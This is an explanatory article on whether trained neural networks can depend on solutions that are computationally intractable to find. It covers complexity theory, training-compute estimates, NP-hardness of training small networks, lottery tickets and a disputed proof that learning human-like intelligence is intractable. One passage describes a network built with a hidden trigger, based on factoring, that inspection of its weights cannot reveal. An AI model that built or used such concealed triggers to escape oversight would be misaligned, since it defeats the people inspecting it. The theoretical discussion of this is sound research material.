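# Whether trained AI systems can rely on solutions that are intractable to find

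## What "intractable to find" means for a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by starting from random values, measuring the network's error on some examples, changing every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each step uses only a small batch of examples. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) describes the weights of the largest language models as trillions of knobs that start at random settings and that training turns a little after each attempt to predict the next word.

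Training is therefore a search, and computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory searches and other computations need. One of its central findings is that a short solution may exist and be easy to recognise, while every known method of finding it takes impossibly long. So there may be excellent networks that no training run will ever reach. It is less obvious whether a trained model can depend on something that no efficient search would have found. "No" is nearly the right answer, because training found whatever the model depends on, but most of the difficulty is in working out where that reasoning fails.

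### Representable and learnable

A function is representable by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training reaches such a setting with feasible data and compute. Theorists routinely treat these properties separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes what deep networks can express from what gradient-based methods find, with separate theorems and assumptions for each. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) divides learnability into two questions: whether a finite sample contains enough information to determine the function, and whether a tractable procedure exists for extracting that information.

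In a failure of representation, no weights compute the desired function, so no search could succeed. For example, a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 when it is negative, cannot compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". The four possible inputs require b < 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last. Three units are enough, however. One fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, another fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off.

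For a single unit, if weights that separate the examples exist, a simple correction rule is guaranteed to find them. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reproduce the 1962 proof that the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin, the distance between the separating line and the nearest example. A wide margin therefore makes the search short. Larger networks have no such general guarantee. Even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-hard. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar conclude that the existence of good weights gives no general reason to expect a reliable procedure to find them with a realistic amount of computation. They add that many instances in practice may still be easy.

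Whether a search is intractable can also depend on how narrowly one specifies what it must return. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant on learning a single threshold unit whose weights are all 0 or 1. No efficient learner can always return a unit of that form unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The task becomes tractable if the learner may return a unit with any weights. A proof that one particular kind of solution is hard to find therefore does not settle whether training will find a solution that works. Theorists have also proved many learning tasks hard whatever form the answer takes, but those proofs have generally needed stronger assumptions.

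### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size n of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time are called tractable, and all others are called intractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers think the two classes are not equal, but this is still an open question.

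The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to n true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the formula, but a brute-force search may have to try up to 2ⁿ assignments, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. A fast method for either answering the yes-or-no question or finding a satisfying assignment would give a fast method for the other. To find an assignment using only yes-or-no answers, one can set the first variable to true, ask whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable, switch the variable to false if it is not, and repeat for each remaining variable. This takes about n questions.

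A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm for it fails on at least some formulas. This is a worst-case result, and those formulas may or may not ever come up. Average-case hardness is the stronger property that typical instances, drawn from a stated distribution, are hard.

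Training data is drawn from some distribution, so the average case matters most, and here NP-hardness is less help than its reputation suggests. As Blanc and colleagues explain, researchers have tried for decades to show that learning is intractable assuming only that NP-hard problems are. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that a proof by certain standard routes would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe does not collapse. The firm results on unlearnable functions rest instead on cryptographic and other average-case assumptions.

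The basic cryptographic assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and intractable to invert on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications. The best published methods for recovering the primes from their product, called factoring, are far faster on ordinary computers than trying every divisor, but their running time still grows faster than any polynomial. (A large enough quantum computer would factor efficiently.) Checking a proposed factor takes one division. Factoring is probably not NP-hard, so cryptographers rely on a separate, unproven belief that typical products of two large primes are intractable to factor.

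Pseudorandom functions, which can be built from one-way functions, are an extreme case of functions that are easy to represent but intractable to learn. Anyone with a pseudorandom function's secret key can compute it efficiently, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits. A network of modest size with the key built into its weights can compute the function exactly. But as Valiant observed in 1984, no efficient learner can acquire the function from any polynomial number of input-output examples, because predicting the next output better than chance would distinguish the function from a random one.

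The last term, advice, is used in complexity theory for a string of information that is fixed for all inputs of a given length and that an algorithm may consult whenever it runs. The string must be short (polynomial in the input length), but the definition doesn't limit how much computation can go into producing it. Trained weights fit this description well, because a developer trains them once and the model uses them on every query.

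### The elementary bound

Training is itself a computation, determined by the architecture, the data, the random starting point, the optimiser and the number of steps. If a fraction p of runs of this kind end in weights with some property, anyone with the same data and a computer can obtain such weights by repeating the run with new random starting points, on average 1/p times. When p is close to 1, a single run is usually enough. A solution that training finds reliably is therefore tractable to find, given that data, that kind of starting point and that amount of compute.

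A reliable training method for a problem is an algorithm for that problem, so every lower bound that applies to algorithms in general also applies to gradient descent. If someone proved that recovering a certain key from certain data takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, then no training run of 2⁹⁰ steps on that data could recover it except by luck, whatever the architecture. If a training method solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

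"Tractable" and "intractable" describe families of problems of growing size, but a trained model is one finite object. Any single question has a trivially fast algorithm that just prints the answer. So one cannot assess a particular model using complexity classes alone, and has to count operations and compare the total with a practical limit on compute.

### How far a training budget reaches

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used in a training run was for xAI's Grok 4. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 2⁸⁹. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026) reports a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ additions and multiplications, or about 2⁹⁰. That figure comes from Epoch AI estimates that Aatish Bhatia turned into a graphic for the New York Times.

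These numbers are estimates, since the large companies do not disclose how they train. Info Data describes the two usual methods. The first multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the operations per second of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. The second multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed and by six. A network with 100 billion weights and a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²³ operations.

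By contrast, some searches have no known shortcut, such as finding a cipher's 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all would take about 7 × 10¹¹ times the compute estimated for Grok 4 and 3.4 × 10¹¹ times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, even if testing a key took one operation, and it actually takes many. If OpenAI had used all of Astra's compute to guess one such key, its chance of success would have been about three in a trillion, even at one operation per key.

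The headline figures leave out some of the compute used in the search. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, "training compute" covers only a model's final run and omits the earlier experiments, which may use a great deal of compute. Even if those experiments used a hundred times as much as the final run, the total would be about 2⁹⁶, which is still too small by a factor of more than three billion.

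Growth in computing makes longer keys searchable only slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is equivalent to a little over two extra bits of key length each year. If that pace held, which is doubtful, a single training run would reach 2¹²⁸ operations in sixteen or seventeen years. Doubling the key to 256 bits would push the date back by another fifty-five years. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so three more bits more than offset a fivefold increase in compute.

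Training can search very large spaces. If each of a trillion weights had just two positions, there would be 2 to the power of a trillion settings, far more than the 2¹²⁸ possible keys of a 128-bit cipher, yet runs of 2⁹⁰ operations routinely find good ones. A slightly better setting of the weights usually gives a slightly lower error, which guides each step. A sound cipher gives no such guidance, because a key that is right in 127 of its 128 bits decrypts a message to gibberish, just as a random key would. Gradient descent gets similarly little guidance on parity functions, which report whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are 1, although other algorithms solve them easily. The difficulty of a search therefore depends on the structure of the problem and on whether the method can use that structure, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty.

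### What the bound leaves open

The elementary bound holds the data, the starting point and the compute fixed. If one of them changes, or if the question is about something other than finding the weights, a model can rely on something that would be intractable to find.

Data can contain the results of a search that someone else has already done. Blanc and colleagues construct a learning problem where this can be measured. They choose a satisfiability formula in n variables and take its first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. They encode this assignment with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over a longer string so that a decoder can restore it even from a damaged copy. The function to be learned takes a formula and a position i. It outputs the i-th bit of the encoded assignment if the formula is the chosen one, and 0 otherwise.

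How hard a function of this kind is to learn depends on the number of examples. A single useful example reveals the formula, and a learner with unlimited time could then solve it by brute force and know the whole function. With a number of examples proportional to n, the learner has seen most of the encoded bits and needs no search. If P and NP differ, no learner succeeds in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of n. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, learning still takes exponential time when the number of examples is some fixed fraction of n. Increasing that number by a constant factor avoids the exponential running time.

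A network trained on the plentiful version of this data would depend on the solution to a hard formula, and no efficient search would have found that solution from the formula alone. This is consistent with the elementary bound, because the search was easy with that data. To produce the labels, someone must have either solved the formula or chosen the assignment first and written a formula that it satisfies. The problem was constructed for a proof, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are. Some ordinary training data is similar, since human writing contains many proofs, designs and chemical recipes that took people years to find but are quick to copy.

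Luck is a weaker exception. If one random start in a thousand leads to a certain solution, a developer may find it on the first attempt, and the resulting model will depend on something that others would need a thousand runs, on average, to reproduce. Some of this apparent luck is unreported compute, because laboratories run many experiments and keep the best. Odds of one in a thousand are believable for a real model, but odds of three in a trillion are not, and luck is not a reasonable explanation for what a model does on problems of cryptographic difficulty.

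The computation a search requires can also look different when it is spread over many uses. The factor of six in the estimate of training compute covers both making predictions and correcting the weights, and by the usual accounting prediction alone makes up two of the six. The network with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it processes after training, against 6 × 10²³ for training, a ratio of three trillion to one. A search that would be impractical for one answer may take little computation per answer when its result serves trillions of them. Such a result is advice in the technical sense, and it works only where the same information helps with many inputs. For NP-hard problems, the Karp–Lipton theorem gives strong reason to doubt that any short advice could serve for all inputs.

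Whether a solution is intractable to find also depends on who is searching. An outside observer may have a millionth of the developer's compute and, because companies keep their methods private, usually lacks the data and training procedure too. The observer then cannot in practice repeat the search, though it was feasible for the developer. But the observer may have the finished weights, which did not exist when training began. Whether the weights make up for the missing resources depends on what the observer wants to know.

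Finally, an object can be easy to build and hard to analyse. Suppose a developer multiplies two large primes and builds a network that contains only the product. The network behaves normally unless its input includes a number that divides the product exactly and is greater than 1 but smaller than the product. Testing for this takes one division. The developer knows the two numbers that trigger the odd behaviour and can use them at will. An observer who reads every weight will see the product and may even understand the test, but cannot name a triggering input without factoring the product. No one had to do that intractable search to build the network, because the developer started with the primes. However, a person designed this network, and whether gradient descent ever produces structures with the same property on its own is a separate question.

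### Three things called a solution

Much of the confusion about whether models can rely on intractable solutions comes from the word "solution", which can mean a model's weights, the answers it computes when it runs, or an explanation of its behaviour. Difficulty with one of these does not imply difficulty with another.

When the solution is the weights, the search is training, and the elementary bound applies directly. Most of the formal results are about this search, including the NP-hardness of fitting small networks, the limits of gradient descent on parity functions, and a disputed proof that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Experiments that train networks on parity or multiplication with the intermediate steps written out also concern this search, because they change the data but not the function. So do attempts to train networks to recover cryptographic secrets,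 where success would amount to an attack on the cipher.

Even when a model's weights are easy to find, its answers at run time may take a lot of computation, since each new input may pose a new problem. In the formula problem of Blanc and colleagues, a learner could store the one formula it has seen and leave the brute-force search to whoever runs the model. Learning theorists rule this out by requiring the result of learning to run efficiently. They note that without this rule every class of functions would be learnable, because the learner could leave all the work to run time. Learned solvers for NP-hard problems raise most directly the question of whether a fixed set of weights can answer hard instances quickly, and how many of them. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, finding good weights also depends on the model's answers at run time. If the model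 almost never produces a correct attempt, training has almost nothing to reward.

An explanation is what an observer would need to say why the model behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses the word to mean a formal account that need not be readable by humans. Gradient descent lowers the error without producing a reason for the result, so finding the weights this way doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation, even with the same compute. In the network that tests for a factor, the explanation is much harder to find than the weights. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, are a more encouraging case, because researchers have worked out from the weights much of the algorithm that training found.

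## Fitting small neural networks to data

Training can be intractable even for a network with only three units. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network of three threshold units with n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units each receive all n inputs, and the output unit receives only the outputs of those two. Given a list of input points labelled + or −, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network output the right label at every point. Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete, even when the number of points is only proportional to n.

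J. Stephen Judd had shown the year before that training neural networks in general is NP-complete, even if the network only has to label two-thirds of the examples correctly. But the networks in his proof had irregular wiring and grew with the number of inputs, so the difficulty could have come from their architecture. In Blum and Rivest's network, only the number of inputs grows.

### How the proof works

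The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is by a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. The original paper starts from Set-Splitting, where the task is to divide a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar mistakenly give the known problem as 3-dimensional matching.

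Blum and Rivest give each element its own input. They place a + at the origin, a − at every point with a single 1, and, for each listed subset, a + at the point with 1s for exactly its members. In their example, the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so the + points are 000, 110 and 011, and the − points are 100, 010 and 001.

Suppose for now that the output unit fires only when both hidden units fire. Both must then fire at every + point, and at least one must be off at every − point. Splitting the elements into {1, 3} and {2} gives suitable weights. One hidden unit has weights −1, 3, −1 and fires when the weighted sum exceeds −½. The sum is −1 at 100 and 001, where the unit is off, and 0, 2 and 2 at the + points, where it is on. The other hidden unit has weights 3, −1, 3 and the same threshold, and is off only at 010, so the network labels all six points correctly.

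Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a split. Each element goes in the group of a hidden unit that is off at its − point. If some listed subset fell entirely into one group, the same unit would be on at the origin and off at the − point of every member. Each member's weight alone would be negative enough to switch the unit off, so all of them together would also switch it off at a point labelled +, which contradicts the fit. Weights that fit therefore exist exactly when a split exists. The output unit could also combine the hidden units in other ways, which Blum and Rivest rule out by adding three inputs and six points.

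DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved the same hardness result for hidden units whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the hardness does not come from the abrupt jump in a threshold unit. They also noted that with threshold units the problem becomes tractable if the number of inputs is held constant.

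### Real-valued weights

Weights are usually treated as real numbers, which makes exact training harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) showed that the general problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). This class contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. One such question is whether there are real numbers x and y with x + y = 1 and xy = 1 (there are not). "Complete" means that the training problem is in the class and at least as hard as everything else in it. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger. A proposed solution to a satisfiability problem is a short string of bits, but a solution in real numbers may have no short exact description in digits.

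Abrahamsen and colleagues chose their networks' wiring to make training hard, and listed this as a limitation of their result. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed that limitation. Its networks have two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer, with every possible connection between neighbouring layers. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a surface made of flat pieces joined along straight folds. Bertschinger and colleagues place data points that fix the whole surface except for the slope of one strip, which represents an unknown number. A data point where several strips cross forces their slopes to satisfy an addition equation. Encoding multiplication requires both outputs, which share the same folds. With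 a single output, the problem is only NP-complete.

As a result, some datasets made only of whole numbers can be fitted exactly by irrational weights and by no others. Computers cannot store all the digits of such weights, which raises the question of how hard training remains when weights are rounded. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, allow only weights with a polynomial number of bits. Under this limit, training ReLU networks is NP-complete at any depth. Training remains harder for deep networks whose units compute a polynomial such as x². It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the satisfying assignments of a formula. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so thirty layers of squaring can turn a short number into one with a billion times as many digits. The #P-hardness proof relies on a non-standard measure of error that depends on a single bit of such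 a number.

A harsher restriction is to choose every weight from a short list. Doron-Arad (2025) showed in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* that training under this restriction is NP-hard with a single training example or a single hidden unit. He argues that for deep networks with weights of 0, 1 and −1 the problem is not even in NP, but the proof assumes an unproven algebraic conjecture and uses units that multiply and divide. He cautions that engineers who round a model's weights can choose the permitted values, so the result does not directly apply to practical rounding. For the ReLU networks closest to common practice, finding finite-precision weights that fit the data is NP-hard, although a proposed set is easy to check.

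### Why larger networks are easier to fit

All these theorems fix the size of the network and allow any dataset, including one built to encode a puzzle. Practitioners instead use data from photographs or text, and if a network doesn't fit the data, they try a bigger one.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives a short argument for why larger networks are easier to fit. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, all the weights below that layer can be set at random and kept fixed. Each unit then produces a list of numbers, one per example. Because the units are nonlinear, these lists will normally be independent enough for some weighted sum of them to equal any desired list of labels. Only the output weights have to be found, which is a convex problem, meaning every local minimum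 is also a global one, and standard methods solve it efficiently.

Blum and Rivest's construction turns a Set-Splitting problem with n elements and c subsets into a dataset of n + c + 7 points, which is 12 in the small example. A network with that many hidden units can fit the points whether or not the set can be split, so its developer can get a perfect fit without learning how to split the set. The trained network therefore does not depend on a solution that is intractable to find, although a network with two hidden units that fitted the same data would contain one.

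Livni and colleagues cautioned that networks as large as their argument requires will overfit, meaning that they reproduce the training labels but predict new ones badly. They took the result as a sign that training gets gradually easier as networks grow, and their small experiments supported this. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) likewise found that the error surface gains favourable properties as the network grows beyond the size it needs.

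Making the network larger does not always help, however. Livni and colleagues also review proofs, under cryptographic and similar assumptions, that learning can be intractable when a small two-layer network generated the labels, even if the learner may return any efficient predictor, however large. Extra units are also not guaranteed to help when the weights must come from a given list. In Doron-Arad's simplest example, the only permitted weight is 0, so no number of units can produce an output of 2.

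Adding inputs can make a fitting problem tractable, as adding units can. Blum and Rivest consider a variant in which the output unit fires when exactly one of the two hidden units does. Fitting this network is also NP-hard if inputs may take three values. But exactly one hidden unit fires when the product of the two units' weighted sums is negative, and that product expands into a single weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. With those products supplied as additional inputs, about n² of them for n original inputs, a single threshold unit can be fitted to the same data in polynomial time.

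### Learning the Game of Life

In ordinary applications, nobody knows the smallest network that would work, so it is hard to say how much larger than necessary a trained network is. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) chose a task for which they could write down a minimal network by hand. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update at once. A cell with exactly three live neighbours among the eight around it will be alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell will be dead.

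Springer and Kenyon's minimal network applies the same 25 weights at every cell. Let N be the number of live neighbours and C the cell's own state, 1 or 0. With their hand-set weights, two ReLUs compute

A = max(0, N + 0.1C − 3) and B = max(0, N + C − 2),

and another computes max(0, B − 10A), which is 1 if the cell will live and 0 if it will die. A final unit only sharpens the answer. B detects that there are enough live cells, and A cancels it when there are too many:

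| Live neighbours | Cell now | A | B | max(0, B − 10A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | alive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | dead | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | alive | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

They then trained 64 networks of this shape from random starting weights, each on a million random boards. A run counted as a success only if the network became perfectly accurate. Three of the 64 runs (about 4.7%) succeeded. When they tripled the number of units in the hidden layers, more than half the runs succeeded.

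Predicting several steps ahead was much harder. Stacking n copies of the minimal network computes n steps, with 23n + 2 weights, but no minimal network learned to predict even two steps. Success rates for two steps passed one half at four times the minimal width. For three, four and five steps they were still below one half at 24 times the minimal width, the largest that Springer and Kenyon tried. (Networks did better on four steps than on three, which they could not explain and thought might be noise.)

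At three successes in 64 attempts, a developer would need about 21 attempts, on average, to obtain a minimal one-step network. Each attempt takes little compute, so that network is easy to find by the elementary bound. A person who already has a one-step network can build a two-step network by copying it, yet 64 training runs that showed only the board two steps later did not produce one. The experiment measures how hard the solution is to find by one method, and other methods may be far easier.

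Springer and Kenyon explain the benefit of width through the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed. The hypothesis is that a large network succeeds because it contains many small subnetworks, and one of them happens to start with weights from which training works. Rough arithmetic is compatible with this idea. The tripled network contains three copies of the minimal network that share no hidden units, or 45 if copies may overlap. If each copy independently had a three-in-64 chance of training successfully, at least one would succeed 13% of the time with three copies and 88% of the time with 45. The observed success rate, above 50%, lies between the two, though real subnetworks are not independent and interfere with one another during training.

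Whether a minimal network trained successfully depended partly on its random starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took a set of starting weights that had led to success, reversed the sign of one weight at random and trained again, and about 20% of these runs failed. The choice of training boards also mattered, and the minimal network's success rate rose to 14% when each cell was alive with probability 0.35. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards near this density contain more of the borderline cases, with two or three live neighbours, that the network has to get right. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) studied the choice of data further, but none of its minimal networks learned three or more steps.

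A recent follow-up makes luck look less important. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the 25-weight design for one step but replaced the ReLUs with other activation functions. None of their 16 ReLU networks succeeded, which is unsurprising, because at a success rate of 4.7% all 16 runs would fail almost half the time. With units that square their input, 15 of 16 networks succeeded, as did 15 of 16 with SiLU, a standard smooth function that dips slightly below zero before it rises. All 128 runs succeeded when each unit used a quadratic function whose coefficients were also trained, for a total of 34 adjustable numbers.

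Ahmed and Davis attribute this to the shape of the rule. As the number of live neighbours grows, the right answer goes from dead to alive and back to dead. A square function can reverse direction in this way, but a ReLU can't. They conclude that a good match between network and task can replace size. That seems right for this task, but they knew the rule beforehand, and someone facing an unknown rule could only try several functions. Trying ten, as they did, takes little compute here. Their result also differs from the worst-case ranking of Doron-Arad and Mossel, in which polynomial units are harder to train than ReLUs. The two results are compatible because that theorem concerns deep networks and specially constructed data, but the theorem is a poor guide to which unit will make a given task easier to learn.

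### Good subnetworks in random networks

Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets still need training. The usual way to find one is to train the full network, remove the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeat, so finding a ticket takes more computation than ordinary training. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs the task without training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an early example. Researchers selected connections from a large image-recognition network with random weights, without changing any weights, and the resulting subnetwork matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

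Mathematicians have since proved versions of the hypothesis. Suppose the target network has a connection with weight 0.37. Twenty connections with random weights have about a million subsets, and the weights in one of those subsets very probably add up to almost exactly 0.37. Keeping that subset and deleting the other connections imitates the target weight, and repeating this for every weight imitates the whole network. The number of random weights needed per target weight grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. *LotteryCodec* (2025) credits the first proof, which needed a random network polynomially larger than the target, to Malach and colleagues in 2020, and the improvement to a logarithmic factor to two other groups in the same year. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends this work to attention, a central component of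 large language models.

*Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) points out that finding a subset of given numbers with a given sum is an NP-complete problem. The search is still manageable here, because a computer can try a million subsets for each weight. The main obstacle is that the method needs the target weights, and anyone who has those already has a network that works. A developer who has only data must choose which connections to keep by their effect on the error, and choosing them this way is a form of training.

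Finding a good subnetwork inside a random network can therefore be intractable. The existence proofs imply that a random network of moderate size very probably contains a subnetwork that closely imitates any given pseudorandom function, including its secret key. No efficient learner can learn such a function from examples, so none can find the subnetwork from them either, even when the network contains it.

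Researchers are making good progress on finding strong tickets for ordinary tasks. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats their existence as settled and efficient extraction as the open problem. It introduces a method that extracted them reliably in experiments, using about as much compute as standard training.

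## A claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

A hardness result that covers all algorithms also covers training. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning to claim a proof that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, even under ideal conditions. The proof appears to work for learning from arbitrary data. It is disputed whether it also applies to learning from human behaviour, and there is a strong case that it does not.

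### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from examples. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour that a person might show in it, both written as strings of bits. Dr. Ingenia draws the examples from a distribution D of human behaviour. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so there is at least one program that behaves like a human. Dr. Ingenia's program can be of any kind, including a neural network, but it must fit within K bits of memory.

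They call the resulting problem AI-by-Learning. Let n be the length of a situation s in bits, B the set of all behaviours, and B_s the set of behaviours that people might show in s, which has the same size for every s. With probability at least δ(n), Dr. Ingenia must find a program A such that, for a situation drawn at random,

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the success rate of picking a behaviour blindly. Both δ and ε must be non-negligible, which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This is a very low standard. Suppose behaviours are ten bits long, so there are 1,024 of them, and people might show 64 in any given situation. Blind choice then succeeds 6.25% of the time. With situations of 100 bits and ε = 1/n², a program that succeeded 6.26% of the time would meet it.

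Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a low standard. They reason that if meeting it is intractable even with perfect data, then building human-like AI from messy real-world data must be at least as hard.

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. Its proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which every example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that one of two cases holds and must decide which. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a margin that shrinks faster than any 1/nᵈ. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing these cases is NP-hard, despite the large gap between them. Even randomised algorithms cannot solve the problem efficiently, on the standard assumption that they cannot efficiently solve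 every problem in NP.

Suppose someone had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. They could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, with K equal to k. They would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the method is bound to produce a program that does noticeably better than a coin toss in some of these runs. If no program of that size does better than chance, the best score will stay near one half. They could therefore use the best score to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

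### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of human cognition. They argue that because engineers use either tractable procedures or longer ones stopped early, no such system can have solved the learning problem. It must fall below even the theorem's low standard and make errors in exponentially many situations. If a system nevertheless looks human-like, they argue, the tests were not critical enough.

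Van Rooij and colleagues extend the conclusion to language, reasoning, perception and other broad capacities, which they consider open-ended in the same way as cognition as a whole. They also don't think engineers could build human-like cognition piece by piece, because an efficient way to make and join the pieces would be an efficient way to make the whole.

Their main target is the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. They point out that anyone who calls the outcome of a search inevitable needs a procedure that is sure to succeed in a realistic amount of time. This demand is fair whether or not the theorem applies, because good results so far don't guarantee such success.

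### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D means different things in the claim and the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. The appendix also requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution".

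The reduction depends on this change because it runs the method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on these examples, and its score would then not distinguish the two cases. There would be no contradiction, so the proof does not rule out such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance is a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition. A reduction can start from an artificial problem, but it has to end in genuine instances of the problem it is meant to prove hard. Blum and Rivest could turn any Set-Splitting puzzle into training data because their fitting problem allows any dataset, but a proof about human behaviour would have to turn hard puzzles into examples of human behaviour.

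AI-by-Learning can be read in two ways, and Guerzhoy argues that neither supports the conclusion. If D can be anything, the theorem holds but shows only that some easily computed functions are intractable to learn, which theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984. If D is human behaviour, the theorem would be important, but nobody has proved it.

He also shows that if the proof did establish the stronger claim, it would apply equally to tasks that are known to be learnable. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do so. In case that success is dismissed as a fluke, he adds a task that is certainly easy, deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The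 same substitution would imply that learning this task is intractable too.

The underlying mistake is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but a formula in which every condition involves only two variables is easy to solve. Showing that a given formula is hard requires examining its structure. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of random symbols.

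For the same reason, the theorem does not give the lower bound that van Rooij and colleagues wanted. Perfect data and a low standard make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but the requirement to cope with any distribution may make it much harder. Without a way to compare these effects, we cannot conclude that the real engineer's task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

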